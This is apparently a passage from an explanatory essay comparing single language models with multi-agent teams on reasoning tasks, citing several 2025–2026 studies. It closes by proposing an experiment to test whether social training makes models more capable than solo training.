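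In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) looked for eight roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier, in the internal activity of four models. They identified each role by comparing a model's activity when a prompt encouraged that role with its activity when a prompt discouraged it. Tracking the roles didn't clearly predict whether an answer would be right much better than tracking eight random directions in the model's activity, though it should have if the models' performance depended on the roles. Strengthening or weakening particular roles at particular points in the reasoning raised accuracy on three models by between 0.8 and 4.4 percentage points, but lowered it on the fourth from 53.0% to 38.5%.

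A conversational style probably helps small models learn to reason, but there is little evidence of distinct agents inside them. Either way, the finding gives little support to the social route, because the Countdown models developed their dialogues while solving arithmetic puzzles alone, with a reward that a computer could check. They started with some knowledge of conversation, since they had already learned to predict human text, and the experiments don't show whether a model without that background would have developed the same style.

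### Teams against single models

If a discussion inside one model helps, a discussion among several might help more. Teams of models often outperform single models, but they usually use far more computation. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a team of Claude models beat a single one by 90% on an internal test of research tasks, and that such teams use about 15 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as an ordinary chat.

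*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that required combining several facts. The single agent and each team had the same limit on reasoning tokens. The teams included one that worked through the steps in order, one that held a debate, and one whose members took roles such as solver and sceptic. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

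| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single model | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The teams' lead at a limit of 100 tokens means little, because that is too few for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens the single model led by 3 percentage points, and the worst kind of team trailed it by more than 8. With larger token limits, the best teams nearly matched the single model.

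Tran and Kiela explain the single model's advantage with a result from information theory. Suppose one person has read a whole file and another has read only a colleague's summary. The first can always do at least as well, because she could write the same summary and then reason as the second person would. Passing messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. However, this assumes that the single reader takes in the whole file, and real models lose track of parts of their input.

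To test this, they corrupted the material the models were given. When they replaced 30% of it with random words, the single model still did better than the team that worked in steps. When they replaced 70%, the team did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single model's lead but didn't put the team ahead. Teams therefore seem to help when one line of reasoning is likely to go wrong.

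The two approaches also made different mistakes. On one set of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 33% correctly on its own and 29% as a team. But the team got 72 questions right that the single model missed, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given a score of 39%. The team tended to consider more possibilities, while the single model stuck more closely to the question.

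The kind of task matters even more. In 2025 a team led by Yubin Kim compared single agents with groups on tasks that required tools, giving both the same token limits. On financial analysis, which has parts that agents can do separately, a group with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse. According to Tran and Kiela's summary, the benefits of using a group tend to shrink or reverse as the models improve.

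All of these models are much less capable than today's, and the questions in Tran and Kiela's tests take minutes, not months. Their argument from information theory also doesn't apply when each agent sees something the others can't, like the two searchers without radios. But the results still weaken the case that intelligence comes from putting more agents together. When one model can see everything, extra agents help mostly by adding computation, and they have to use some of it to talk to each other.

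### The experiment that would decide it

A direct test would train two copies of the same model with equal amounts of computation. One would train with partners who adapt to it, on social tasks such as negotiating, persuading, maintaining alliances and spotting liars. The other would train alone on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing proofs and programs. Researchers would then test both on tasks from fields new to them, perhaps designing biology experiments, diagnosing faults in machines and playing unfamiliar video games.

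Two more copies would make the result easier to interpret. One would train on random rewards, to measure how much ability training brings out regardless of what it rewards. The other would play board games against itself, to separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of having to understand people. The social and solo tasks would also need to be equally varied, since GameSmith's scores rose with the number of games.

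The experiment should run at several scales. If the social copy did better on the new fields and its lead grew with more computation, that would be strong evidence for the social route. If the solo copy did better, or the two levelled off together, it would be hard to argue that social training has any special power. A small lead for either copy at one scale would be weak evidence either way.

GameSmith seems to be the closest anyone has come. It tested four models, using the same teacher and the same amount of text for games and non-game problems. But few of its games were social, its self-play stage had no solo counterpart, and its tests were mostly mathematics and logic, which the models trained on non-game problems had already practised. Kim and colleagues' comparison of dialogues with monologues controls for the problems very well, but both versions were learning to solve Countdown arithmetic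 puzzles. They also found that training on the Countdown dialogues helped a model learn to recognise false political headlines. However, they compared it only with a model that had neither kind of training, so monologues might have helped just as much.

Chance differences between models are another obstacle. In GameSmith, the advantage of games over non-game problems ranged from −5.8 to 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. If that spread is typical, researchers would need about 36 different base models for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of two points.

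Even the solo copies would already have learned a lot about people from human text. Researchers could avoid this by training agents from scratch, as with the hide-and-seek agents, but such agents know too little to attempt most of the tests. The practical version of the experiment can show whether more social training helps a model that has already read about social life, but not whether a mind could do without social learning altogether.
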